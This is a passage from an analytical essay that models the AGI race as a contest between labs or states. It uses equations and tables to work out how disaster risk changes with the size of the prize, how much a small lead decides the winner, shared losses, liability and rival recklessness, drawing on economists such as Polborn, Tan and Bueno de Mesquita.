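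Even in Bostrom's analysis, making the prize bigger has little effect beyond a certain point. In one of his models, delaying superintelligence allows time for safety work, but 2.5% of people die each year while they wait. If that work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, launching at once is best by his formula when the risk is below 18.6%. The threshold would rise only to 19.2% if success brought eternal life instead of 1,400 years of life. Once the prize is worth far more than ordinary life, the decision depends only on the chance of living to receive it, so the prize's exact size cancels out here too.

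In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also thinks Bostrom's calculation ignores what people want. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in order to live to 1,000. And he complains that Bostrom says nothing about asking for their consent.

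In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he wasn't defending this narrow view as correct. He thought it might be part of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately. That is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but it means the 97% is not his estimate of an acceptable risk.

But counting future generations does not always favour caution. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future makes the planner more careful if AI brings only wealth, because a disaster would destroy more. If AI also extends life, though, future generations would live longer too. In one of his examples, a planner who values all generations equally would accept a risk of up to 50% to double everybody's lifespan. I think Häggström's point about preferences is harder to answer, because a contestant's self-deterrence depends on what it actually values.

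### From a single gamble to a contest

The limits that Jones and Bostrom calculate apply to someone who must accept or refuse a single gamble. A contestant chooses how much effort to exert, and stops well before the whole gamble becomes a bad one, because the last unit of effort has to be worth the risk it adds. The table applies their limits to the fixed-loss version of the worked model, assuming that effort has no drawback except the added risk and that the loser goes on living as people do now.

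| What success brings the winner | Highest risk worth taking in a single gamble | Risk in the worked model |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite wealth, with faster flattening | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Infinite wealth | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Infinite wealth and half the death rate | 30% | 10.5% |
| 20 more years of life | 33% | 11.6% |
| A 1,400-year life, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 15.6% |
| A 1,400-year life | 97% | 37.9% |

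The contestants' risk ranges from under 1% to nearly the ceiling, although the danger of each unit of effort is the same in every row. Self-deterrence is strong if the prize is only money and disaster means death, and weak if the prize is a cure for ageing.

More wealth should tempt people least when they are already rich. On a scale where an average American life counts as 6 and the best possible life as 7, someone who consumes a hundred times the average is already at 6.99. For that person, even infinite wealth would justify only about a 0.14% risk of disaster in a single gamble, or about 0.05% in the worked model. A rich founder who knowingly runs a much larger risk must want something else, such as a longer life, power, or credit for the achievement. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than money does. Nobody has estimated how quickly the value of additional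 glory declines.

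## When a small lead decides who wins

The 39% ceiling in the worked model depends on the raffle rule, under which a small lead adds little to the chance of winning. A contestant that puts in 10% more effort than its rival wins 52% of the time instead of 50%. If the same lead added more, both contestants would accept more danger to get it.

### Making a lead count for more

Raising each effort to a power, a, changes the decisiveness of the contest. If the contestants put in x and y, the first wins with probability

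x^a / (x^a + y^a).

Suppose the prize is so large that the cost of effort hardly matters, and that there is no fixed loss. When the two contestants are level, 1% more effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by about a/2 percent and lowers the chance that the prize survives by hx percent. Both contestants raise their effort until these two effects are equal, at hx = a/2, so the risk of disaster is 1 − e^(−a/2).

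| Decisiveness (a) | Chance of winning with 10% more effort than the rival | Effort of each | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 50 | 39% |
| 2 | 55% | 100 | 63% |
| 3 | 57% | 150 | 78% |
| 10 | 72% | 500 | 99% |

At a = 3, a small lead is still far from guaranteeing a win, yet the ceiling on the risk of disaster is twice as high as under the raffle rule. At a = 10, the prize survives about one contest in 150. Under the raffle rule, making the prize a hundred times larger, from 100 to 10,000, raised the risk only from 14% to 38%, and an even larger prize would have added less than a percentage point. Increasing a, by contrast, keeps raising the ceiling.

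The ceiling is low only if extra effort barely improves a contestant's chance of winning. For a ceiling of 1%, a would have to be about 0.02, so a contestant that put in twice its rival's effort would win just 50.3% of the time.

These figures hold only if the prize is large enough to make the cost of effort negligible, and the more decisive the contest, the larger that prize must be. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) reports that in a contest without danger, two contestants together spend the whole prize once a reaches 2. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that no pair of fixed efforts is stable above 2. Each contestant would lose money on average, so one would do better to quit. With danger, fixed efforts can be stable above 2 because effort no longer grows in proportion to the prize. At the usual cost of 1 per unit of effort, they are stable at a = 3 if the prize is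 above about 165, and at a = 10 if it is above about 44,000. At a prize of about 44,000, each contestant in the a = 10 contest exerts 400 units and the risk is 98%.

A fixed loss gives more protection. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a winner that triggers a disaster loses something worth as much as the prize, while the loser is unharmed. The risk is then 18% at a = 1, 32% at a = 3 and 44% at a = 10. It approaches 50% as a grows but never passes it, because at 50% winning is worth nothing on average and there is no reason to compete.

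In general, a more decisive contest can raise the risk these contestants accept, but only up to the highest risk worth taking in a single gamble. For example, contestants that wanted infinite wealth accepted a 2.4% risk under the raffle rule and would accept almost 7.1% in a very decisive contest. This limit depends on the loser being safe.

### When the highest effort always wins

The worked model becomes an all-pay auction if the highest effort wins for certain. This version keeps the hazard of 0.01 and the cost of 1 per unit, and again omits the fixed loss. As in the safe auction, the contestants have to bid at random.

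They choose efforts between zero and some top level, b. Siegel (2008), in *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*, calls this level a contestant's reach. It is the effort at which even certain victory would only just pay for itself. A contestant that exerts b wins a prize worth V × e^(−hb) on average and pays b, so

b × e^(hb) = V.

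Betto and Thomas (2024) proved in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers* that two-player auctions of this kind, in which effort can change the value of the prize, have exactly one equilibrium. If the contestants are equal, each expects to gain nothing. On average, then, the part of the prize that survives must equal what the two spend together, which gives a quick way to find the overall risk.

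| Prize | Average effort with no danger | Average effort with danger | Top effort | Risk at the top effort | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 33 | 56.7 | 43% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 122 | 174.6 | 83% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 267 | 338.6 | 97% | 95% |

Danger still reduces effort greatly. When the prize grows a hundredfold, the top effort grows only sixfold, and the average effort is about a twentieth of what it would be in a safe auction. But there is no longer a ceiling on the risk, even though the contestants' spending alone could suggest that fear of disaster was working well. The top effort rises by 118 units when the prize goes from 100 to 1,000, and by another 164 when it goes to 10,000. For still larger prizes, the rise in top effort with each tenfold increase approaches 230 units, which is enough to divide the chance of survival by ten.

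Here the direct cost of effort eventually stops the contestants from raising their effort further. If effort were free, each could always gain by slightly exceeding its rival's effort, however unlikely the prize was to survive, because a small chance of winning an intact prize is better than certain loss.

Betto and Thomas also analysed contests in which only one side's effort does damage. In their example, an attacker invades a territory, and its own force ruins part of what it hopes to capture. If each unit of force does at least as much damage as it costs, the attacker wins less than a third of the time, even when attack and defence cost the same. The damage here is certain rather than a risk, but the result suggests that a contestant that holds back for fear of ruining the prize can expect to lose often to one without that fear.

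### A threshold that nobody can see

Polborn's 2025 model combines decisiveness with a disaster that strikes everyone. Each contestant decides how far to loosen the limits on a new technology, such as how much an AI system may do without human approval. Looser limits make the technology stronger and have no direct downside. The strength of a contestant's technology replaces effort in the rule above, with decisiveness a.

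A disaster happens if any contestant's strength reaches a certain level, but nobody knows what that level is. The contestant with the loosest limits is the most likely to reach it, so that contestant alone determines the risk. Every contestant gets a payoff of −1 in a disaster and 0 if a rival wins without one, so a prize of 0.1 is a tenth as good as a disaster is bad. Polborn suggests that the same model fits criminal gangs fighting over a city. More violence helps a gang win, but past some unknown point the government cracks down on all the gangs.

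In equilibrium, every contestant chooses the same limits. A contestant with stricter limits than its rivals could loosen them to match without adding any risk, and it would win more often.

Whether they stop short of the maximum depends on the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when effort rises by 1%. For two contestants with a prize V, restraint requires

survival elasticity ≥ a × V / (4 + 2V).

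This is the general condition from the second section without the direct cost. Loosening the limits by 1% raises the chance of winning by a/4 of a percentage point, which is worth a/4 percent of the prize V. It also raises the risk of a disaster, which would bring a loss of 1 plus half the prize. If the elasticity is below the value on the right, loosening the limits slightly more raises the expected payoff.

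In Polborn's numerical example, risk rises in a straight line with effort. The elasticity then equals the risk divided by the chance of survival, so it is 0.11 at a risk of 10% and 1 at a risk of 50%. The table shows the lowest risk that two contestants can settle on, calculated with his formula.

| Decisiveness (a) | Prize of 0.1 | Prize of 1 | Unlimited prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 14.3% | 33.3% |
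| 3 | 6.7% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 19.2% | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| 30 | 41.7% | 83.3% | 93.8% |

With an unlimited prize, the risk is a/(a + 2). All these figures hold only if the technology can become that dangerous. If the risk were only 30% even with no limits, two contestants with a prize of 0.1 would abandon all limits once a reached 18.

In this table, the size of the prize has a large effect on the risk when the prize is small compared with the disaster. Further increases in the prize have less and less effect, while greater decisiveness keeps raising the risk towards 100%. Polborn thinks nearly everyone would refuse a coin toss between the prize and disaster. That would rule out prizes above 1, but not a risk of 83%.

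The bottom left figure is the most surprising. A contestant guaranteed a prize of 0.1 if no disaster happens should accept a disaster risk of at most 9.1%. In the contest, it runs a risk of 41.7% for an even chance of the same prize. This could not happen in the worked model, however decisive a small lead was, because a contestant that found the gamble too dangerous could leave it to its rival. Here the disaster kills the loser too, so losing offers no protection.

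Both contestants understand the danger, yet even at a = 3 each expects to end up 0.02 worse off than if there had been no contest.

### Restraint that does not come back

The figures in the table are the best the contestants can hope for. Maximal recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because if a rival has already dropped every limit, stricter limits would reduce a contestant's chance of winning without making anyone safer. In the straight-line example, every level of risk between the table's figure and the maximum is an equilibrium too. Two contestants with a prize of 0.1 and a = 3 could be stuck at a risk of 6.7%, 20%, or the maximum.

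Polborn relies on an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that people in this position will settle on the best equilibrium. Polborn also notes that if they choose their limits in turn rather than all at once, the best equilibrium is the only one. That is reassuring if everyone starts with strict limits. But if one contestant loosens its limits by mistake, or because it wrongly believes a rival has done so, the others have a reason to follow, and then nobody gains by being the first to tighten them again.

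The contestant that values winning most pushes up the risk that everyone takes. Suppose that one contestant values the prize at 0.1 and the other at 1, with a = 3. If both valued it at 0.1, they could settle on a risk of 6.7%. Because one values it at 1, the lowest possible risk is 33%, and the more cautious contestant loosens its limits to match. Caution among most of the contestants is therefore a poor guide to the risk that they will all run.

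Polborn found that the risk is highest with two contestants and falls as more join. A slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat every rival when there are many of them. With a prize of 0.1 and a = 3, his formula gives a risk of 6.7% for two contestants and 2.6% for ten.

A year later, Polborn and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026). In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an industry with a fixed pool of resources puts more of it into speed when more firms share it. Polborn had also proved his earlier result only for prizes no larger than the loss from disaster. When the prize is unlimited and a = 1, the same formula gives a risk of 33% for two contestants and 47% for ten. With more rivals, each contestant has a smaller expected prize to lose, and for a very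 large prize this outweighs the weaker incentive to pull ahead. So Polborn's paper is poor support for the idea that a crowded AGI race would be safer.

### What makes a technology race decisive

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a similar conclusion about decisiveness with a different model. Two states of unequal ability compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each can give up some performance for safety, and only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. When states don't know their rival's ability, greater decisiveness always raises the risk, unless the risk is zero.

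When both states know exactly how far apart they are, they both choose full safety if performance has almost no effect on who wins. If instead the better performer is certain to win and neither state gets anything from the other's success, the leader can give up exactly its lead in performance to be safer. A leader whose lead is a tenth of the performance it would lose by being fully safe therefore runs a 90% risk of disaster. Two equal states run a risk of 100%. An earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues covered only the case where the better performer is certain to win, so it left out the uncertainty that makes caution less damaging to a state's chances of winning.

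That uncertainty also affects whether states should know about each other's progress. Openness lets a state that is far behind give up, but it also shows close rivals that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness makes the race safer except when the race is very decisive.

They argue that decisiveness is low while researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when they are improving something that exists. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much a slightly larger effort would help. As the route to a bomb became clearer, American scientists began to conceal their results. If AGI development follows the same pattern, self-deterrence will be strongest early on, when the technology is probably least dangerous, and weakest near the end.

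### Is AGI a winner-take-all contest?

Researchers who model the AGI race usually assume a large reward for coming first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do, and so does the research organization RAND in its model of the trade-off between a first-mover advantage and the risks of going faster. So far, the AI market doesn't look much like a contest with such a reward.

The lead in AI has changed hands quickly. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that OpenAI looked unstoppable until late 2025, then Google took the lead, and by spring Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts a developer as being at the frontier if nobody offers a better model for the same price. Developers typically stay at the frontier for only a few months, and the number there rose from two to eight in three years.

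Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the competition between the United States and China has no finish line, because knowledge about AI leaks to rivals. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1, its first reasoning model, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Rivals also train their own models on the outputs of a leader's models. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges of this kind with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Customers can also switch between AI models easily, unlike users of a social network, who would leave their friends behind.

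Leads in some technologies do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a few producers have stayed ahead for decades. They think AI is different because it depends less on factories and on skills that nobody has written down.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is the obvious way to gain a lasting lead. A lab that reached it a month early might pull further ahead every month. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would keep growing, since returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would still be scarce. They add that unless the returns were exponential, a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

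But a lasting lead may not need any of this. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated two competing economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some runs, the leader deployed its AI more widely, learned from using it and spent the profits on more hardware, and the gap kept growing even though the AI did not improve itself. In others, imitation closed the gap. Sytsma concludes that permanent dominance is possible but not inevitable. He assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under control, so his simulations are evidence about the size of the prize but not about the risk of disaster.

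A companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, distinguishes catching up in capability from catching up in economic outcomes. DeepSeek's success is evidence of catching up in capability. Although the OECD presents evidence of churn, it expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because the companies that already own the chips and data centres may pull further ahead.

The churn is also weaker evidence of low decisiveness than it appears. It shows that a lead doesn't last, which makes each prize smaller. Decisiveness is about how much a small lead helps while firms are competing for the prize, and customers who switch easily may give a slightly better model a lot of business. Anthropic's rise followed the success of a single coding tool. The AI market could be a series of fairly decisive contests for modest prizes, ending with one for an enormous prize, or it could go on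 as it is. Past market shares can't show which will happen, and Gan's figure for the value of a month's head start depends on an assumed racing speed.

Self-deterrence depends on how decisive the contestants believe the contest to be. American officials describe AI as a contest that speed decides. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite share human goals. Arbel and Tokson worry that such talk could create the race it describes. In the worked model, if two contestants both mistook a raffle for a contest with a = 3, each would exert 150 units of effort instead of 50. Each would still have an even chance of winning, but the risk of disaster would be 78%.

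## When rivals can cause the same disaster

Holding back lowers the risk of disaster only if a contestant's own effort affects that risk. In the basic worked model it did, because the winner's effort alone determined whether the prize survived. A disaster in that model did not harm the loser. An AGI disaster would probably harm the losers too, so a contestant that fears one has to consider its rivals' effort as well as its own.

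When rivals can cause the same disaster, a contestant's effort may add to the risk that everyone faces. It may instead change only who triggers the disaster, not how likely it is. Or it may make no difference, because a rival is already taking a bigger risk. A company that wants to justify racing can therefore argue that its effort doesn't add to the risk.

### A loss that everyone shares

Take the version of the worked model in which effort costs almost nothing and a winner that triggers a disaster suffers a fixed loss, D. Suppose that the loser now suffers the same loss, while the winner's effort still determines the risk. In equilibrium,

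hx = V / (2(V + D)),

so the risk of disaster is 1 − e^(−V / (2(V + D))).

| Fixed loss | Risk if only the winner suffers it | Risk if both suffer it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Equal to the prize | 17.8% | 22.1% |
| 9 times the prize | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 99 times the prize | 0.33% | 0.50% |

Rivals who share the loss from a disaster still hold back, but less than they would if only the winner suffered it. However large the loss, the risk of disaster stays below one and a half times what it would be if only the winner suffered.

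When only the winner can suffer the loss, a contestant has two reasons to hold back. The possible loss makes winning less attractive, and extra effort makes a disaster more likely if the contestant wins. When the loser suffers too, a contestant can't avoid the loss by losing. At equal efforts a disaster is just as likely whoever wins, so the possible loss no longer makes winning less attractive, but each contestant still has the second reason to limit its own effort.

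Each contestant still ignores the harm it does to its rivals. In Gan's model, each of the three labs counts only its own stake, which is a third of what a disaster would destroy. So it behaves as if every private benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large. Gan calculated that the risk of disaster would fall from 75% to 33% if each lab counted all the harm from its own research while still competing for the prize.

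### A disaster that happens whoever launches

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that if a disaster would hit everyone, its size has no effect on the race.

In his model, two players can each launch AGI at any moment. The first to launch becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. Let S be the chance that the AGI is safe, V its value, C the cost of launching it, and k the follower's share of the value. A disaster costs each player D. The leader expects

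(1 − k)·S·V − (1 − S)·D − C,

and the follower expects

k·S·V − (1 − S)·D.

Players race to launch as long as leading is better than following. To find the point where they become indifferent, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The expected loss, (1 − S)·D, is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving

V = C / ((1 − 2k)·S).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Both players want to launch first once AGI is worth more than this threshold, which does not depend on D.

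Suppose that AGI is worth 100, launching costs 10, and a launch has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 1,000. The leader, who launches first, expects 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. The follower gets nothing if the launch goes well, and so expects −200. Leading is better by 70, so both players try to launch first, although both would be better off if nobody launched.

These players would race for AGI if it were worth more than 12.5, but the leader would come out ahead on average only if it were worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. A worse disaster widens the region. For example, a loss of 10,000 would raise the upper limit to about 2,500 without changing the lower one. The condition Tan prints for the region to exist doesn't follow from his equations, but the error is harmless. If the follower gets nothing, the region exists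 whenever a disaster is possible and would cause any loss.

In Tan's model, safety research gradually raises S while the players wait, so launching earlier is more dangerous. But when he compares leading and following, he assumes that someone launches on the same date either way. The risk is therefore the same, and a player decides only who launches. Tan's claim that a player that waits has no effect on the likelihood of catastrophe is true only if its rival is about to launch anyway.

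If waiting delays the launch, the loss stops cancelling. Suppose that when a player holds back, its rival launches later, by which time the chance of survival has risen from S to S′. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better than following only when

S·V − C > (S′ − S)·D.

The right side is the extra safety from waiting multiplied by the loss. The left side is 70 in the example. The table assumes that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

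| If one player waits, its rival launches | Gain in the chance of survival (percentage points) | Loss that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| At the same moment | 0 | No loss is large enough |
| A day later | 0.006 | 12,000 times the prize |
| A month later | 0.17 | 400 times the prize |
| A year later | 2 | 35 times the prize |

The company that counted every American life had a fixed loss of 850 times the prize. With these numbers, it would wait if waiting delayed the launch by a month, but not if the delay was only a day.

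Tan's approach has a good defence, though. A player that expects its rival to launch in a month can wait and launch one day before the rival, giving up only a day of safety research. The rival can foresee this and plan to launch a day earlier still. Repeated steps like these could move the launch forward by years, even though the loss at each step is too small to matter to any player.

But this works only if a lead of one day wins everything. If a lead must be a month long to be worth much, each step gives up a month of safety, and a large enough loss stops the process. A shared loss cancels out when the contest is extremely decisive, but under the raffle rule the same loss cut the risk from 39% to 0.5%.

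The size of the disaster also matters in other models where restraint can change the outcome. In RAND's model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Tan says that mutual restraint becomes stable in this model once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that RAND models the choice before a race begins, while his players are already in one. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that even in a race under way, a high enough risk of a common disaster rules out racing forever.

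*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch an AI product now or spend one period testing it first. Each firm is liable for part of any harm its product does. When the technology is fairly likely to be safe, competition can make both launch too early. At a higher risk, the firms launch too late, because each would like the other to go first and reveal whether the technology works. At a higher risk still, neither launches early. The disaster in this model is survivable, since a firm can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, so the results are better evidence about ordinary AI accidents than about extinction.

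Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone, would do little to slow the race, because it would only raise the players' estimate of D. That prediction depends on the same assumption. If holding back can delay a launch by a month or a year, a higher estimate of D could make a player wait.

### Liability and shared prizes

Tan proposes two ways to slow the players down. One is to make only the leader face an extra penalty if its AGI proves unsafe. The follower doesn't face this penalty, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan sets the penalty so that the players wait until launching would benefit them as a pair. A disaster causes them a combined loss of 2D, so the penalty must also be 2D. In the example, a penalty of 2,000 raises the launch threshold from 12.5 to 512.5.

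Nobody could collect the money after human extinction, so Tan suggests that a company deposit it beforehand and forfeit it if the company launches without an independent safety certificate. He admits that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

Even the full penalty wouldn't stop players from launching at a loss. When AGI is worth 512.5, a leader that launches expects to lose 200, including the penalty. It would expect to lose the same amount if it were the follower, so it has no reason to prefer waiting.

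The other remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the prize. At an even split there is no advantage in being first, and the race to launch disappears. The share needed to reach the same threshold of 512.5 is

k = (1 − S)·D / (C + 2(1 − S)·D),

which is 48.8% in the example. Unlike a tax, which barely reduced the risk in the worked model when the prize was very large, sharing also makes losing more attractive.

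One proposal for doing this is a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits from successful AGI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the idea in a race where safety precautions slow firms down and the winner's precautions determine the risk for everyone. The agreement would be hard to enforce if, as Tan expects, the first country to build AGI dominates its rival economically and militarily. It is unclear who would then make that country hand over almost half of the gains.

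Sharing research might avoid that problem. Gan considers labs that publish all their findings about AI capabilities immediately. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research moves the whole industry forward, so each bears the full risk of its own contribution. The labs then slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, publication would work less well because labs would delay it or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

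### A rival that seems more reckless

So far the two sides have been equally dangerous. Suppose instead that one of Tan's players thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Launching first would reduce the risk of losing 1,000 by ten percentage points, which is worth 100. This exceeds the launch cost of 10, so the player would want to launch even if AGI itself were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the disaster, so players who fear AGI more have a stronger reason to build it first.

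The leaders of AI companies seem to hold beliefs of this kind. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) discusses a forthcoming book by Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Cowen says that each of them thinks the others can't be trusted with extremely powerful AI, and he believes they are sincere. But at most one of them can be right that his own company is the safest.

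The worked model can show the effect of such a belief. Suppose both contestants lose 9 times the prize in a disaster, and again ignore the cost of effort. In equilibrium, each exerts 5 units and the risk is 4.9%. If one contestant instead knows that its rival will exert 50 units whatever happens, its best reply is about 22. Exerting 22 units rather than 5 lowers the overall risk from 36% to 33%, because the more careful contestant wins more often. The shared loss gives this contestant a reason to race, since it would also suffer from a disaster its rival caused. If only the winner could suffer the loss, its best reply would still be about 5.

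This reasoning is dangerous when the belief is wrong. If each contestant mistakenly expects the other to exert 50 units, both exert 22 and the risk of disaster is about 20%, four times the equilibrium level. Each could then see the other's 22 units as partial confirmation of its fears.

In some models, including Polborn's, a contestant that lags behind can't affect the risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that the risk depends only on the most advanced technology, so a firm that is behind would give up profits by stopping without making anyone safer. When the danger is high, two firms with equally advanced technology in this model would each like to stop, but only if the other stops too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a similar position at Davos in January 2026, answering "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused.

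### "Others will doom us anyway"

A familiar argument for building dangerous AI is that somebody else will build it otherwise. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that a safety treaty would be unstable because anyone who fell months behind might never catch up. A more pessimistic version is that rivals will probably cause a disaster whatever one company does, so its caution is pointless.

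Suppose that either contestant's effort can cause a disaster, regardless of who wins, and that the two risks are independent. The first contestant's effort leaves a chance of survival Sx, and its rival's leaves Sy. If effort has no direct cost, the first contestant expects

Sx·Sy·(p·V + D) − D.

Here Sy multiplies both the prize the contestant might win and the loss it might avoid. A more dangerous rival therefore worsens the contestant's prospects but doesn't change its best level of effort. If the rival destroys everything, the contestant's effort makes no difference, so it should choose its effort for the case in which the rival doesn't. In that case, its own risk matters just as much as it would if the rival posed no risk.

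In Gan's model, too, the hazard from rival labs multiplies a lab's whole payoff, so it drops out of the lab's decision about how fast to go. A lab therefore has no reason to speed up just because a rival will probably cause a disaster.

If effort has a direct cost, a contestant has reason to make less effort against a dangerous rival, because the cost stays the same while the expected prize shrinks. In the original worked model, with a prize of 100, effort falls from 15.0 to 13.8 when either contestant's effort can destroy the prize. This small reduction depends on the assumption that contestants would keep what they save on effort even if the disaster happened.

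Even so, the contest remains dangerous. With a very large prize and no fixed loss, each contestant still exerts 50 units of effort, but there are now two sources of danger and the total risk is 63%. If both contestants would also lose something worth as much as the prize, the total risk falls to 28%.

The gloomy argument is stronger when the risks aren't independent. If two companies build nearly identical systems, the same hidden flaw could make both fail, so the second would add little to the danger from the first. Choi and colleagues think this is realistic because developers adapt most AI systems from a small number of underlying models. In their model, greater similarity makes a race to launch too early more likely, because it also raises the chance that both technologies are safe.

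A company that claims its effort adds no risk has to show that its system would fail only where a rival's would have failed anyway. This is hard for a company at the frontier to show, because its system is new in some respects and rivals may copy what it discovers.

When a rival can cause the same disaster, a contestant can no longer protect itself by quitting. In the contest where the winner's effort sets the risk and both sides would suffer a loss equal to the prize, each exerts 25 units and the risk is 22.1%. If one side quits and the other keeps its effort at 25, the risk is still 22.1%, because the remaining contestant is certain to win. If the first side halves its effort instead, it still wins a third of the time and creates less danger when it does, so the overall risk falls to 18.7%. A contestant that can't influence its rival may therefore be safer slowing down than quitting.

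The result is different if the rival reacts. A lone contestant could win this contest with almost no effort. But if one company leaves the AGI race, several others are still competing.

### Racing for a losing bet

When quitting doesn't protect them from a disaster, contestants may race even if winning isn't worth it. Suppose that the prize is 100, a disaster gives each contestant a payoff of −100, the winner's effort determines the risk, and the contest has a decisiveness of 3. Each contestant exerts 75 units of effort, and the risk is 53%. Even the winner's average payoff is negative, at −5.5. A contestant that competes has an expected payoff of −29, because it might lose the contest and still suffer the disaster. Both compete because a contestant that quit while its rival carried on as before would have an expected payoff of −53.

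Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that enough competitors can have the same effect, because a more crowded industry puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety. Once the number of firms exceeds what they call the critical market size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race for it anyway.

The risk that rivals will cause the same disaster would explain how an executive could sincerely call AGI a bad bet and still spend billions on it. It also suggests why such executives might ask for regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. So a public request for regulation is weak evidence of either altruism or hypocrisy.

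When every firm gets more resources, such as computing power, AGI always arrives sooner. The extra resources reduce the risk that AGI will be disastrous below the critical size and increase that risk above it.

The likely explanation is how firms value delay. If AGI is a good bet, a firm wants speed both to beat its rivals and to enjoy the benefits sooner. When resources are plentiful, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so impatience matters less and the firm can spend more on safety. If AGI is a bad bet, the firm welcomes delay, which gives it some reason to go slowly despite its rivals. But when resources are plentiful, going slowly gains little delay, so that reason weakens and the firm puts more of its resources into speed.

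Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms and safer in one with many. Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. We can't tell which side of the cutoff the AI industry is on just by counting companies, because the cutoff presumably also depends on how large the prize and the disaster are.

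A firm may also be able to slow its rivals by committing to go slowly itself. According to UChicago Harris, competitors in this model should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. The firm's restraint then has a benefit beyond the danger it removes directly, and it is wrong to claim that others will race regardless of what the firm does.

Gan is less optimistic. When one lab in his model slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule. A small cut in speed might even lead the others to speed up. With three labs, this happens if the commercial prize is worth less than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is worth more than that, the other two slow down as well.

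## When losing is feared as much as disaster

The case for restraint in the first section depends on losing to a rival being better than disaster. In the worked model so far, a loser got nothing unless a disaster happened. But a country whose rival builds AGI might expect to share in the benefits, or to be conquered. A contestant that fears losing almost as much as disaster has little reason to hold back, however terrible the disaster would be.

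### The gap between winning and losing

Take the version of the worked model in which both contestants suffer the fixed loss D, the winner's effort sets the risk, and effort costs almost nothing. If no disaster happens, the winner gets W and the loser gets L, which can be negative. Suppose that the first contestant wins with probability p, and that the prize survives with probability Sx if it wins and Sy if its rival does. Its expected payoff is

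p·Sx·(W + D) + (1 − p)·Sy·(L + D) − D.

When the two contestants are level, one more unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by 1/(4x). Winning instead of losing is worth W − L if the prize survives. The same unit also makes disaster more likely if the contestant wins, which happens half the time, and a disaster then costs it W + D. At equilibrium these effects balance:

(W − L) / (4x) = h(W + D) / 2.

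The chance of survival multiplies both sides, so it cancels. Solving for hx gives (W − L) / (2(W + D)), and the risk of disaster is

1 − e^(−(W − L) / (2(W + D))).

Restraint therefore depends on the gap between winning and losing relative to the gap between winning and disaster. The table shows the risk when the fixed loss is 9 times the value of winning.

| Payoff from losing | Risk of disaster |
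|---|---|
| As good as winning (L = W) | 0% |
| Nothing (L = 0) | 4.9% |
| As bad as winning is good (L = −W) | 9.5% |
| Half as bad as disaster (L = −4.5W) | 24.0% |
| As bad as disaster (L = −9W) | 39.3% |

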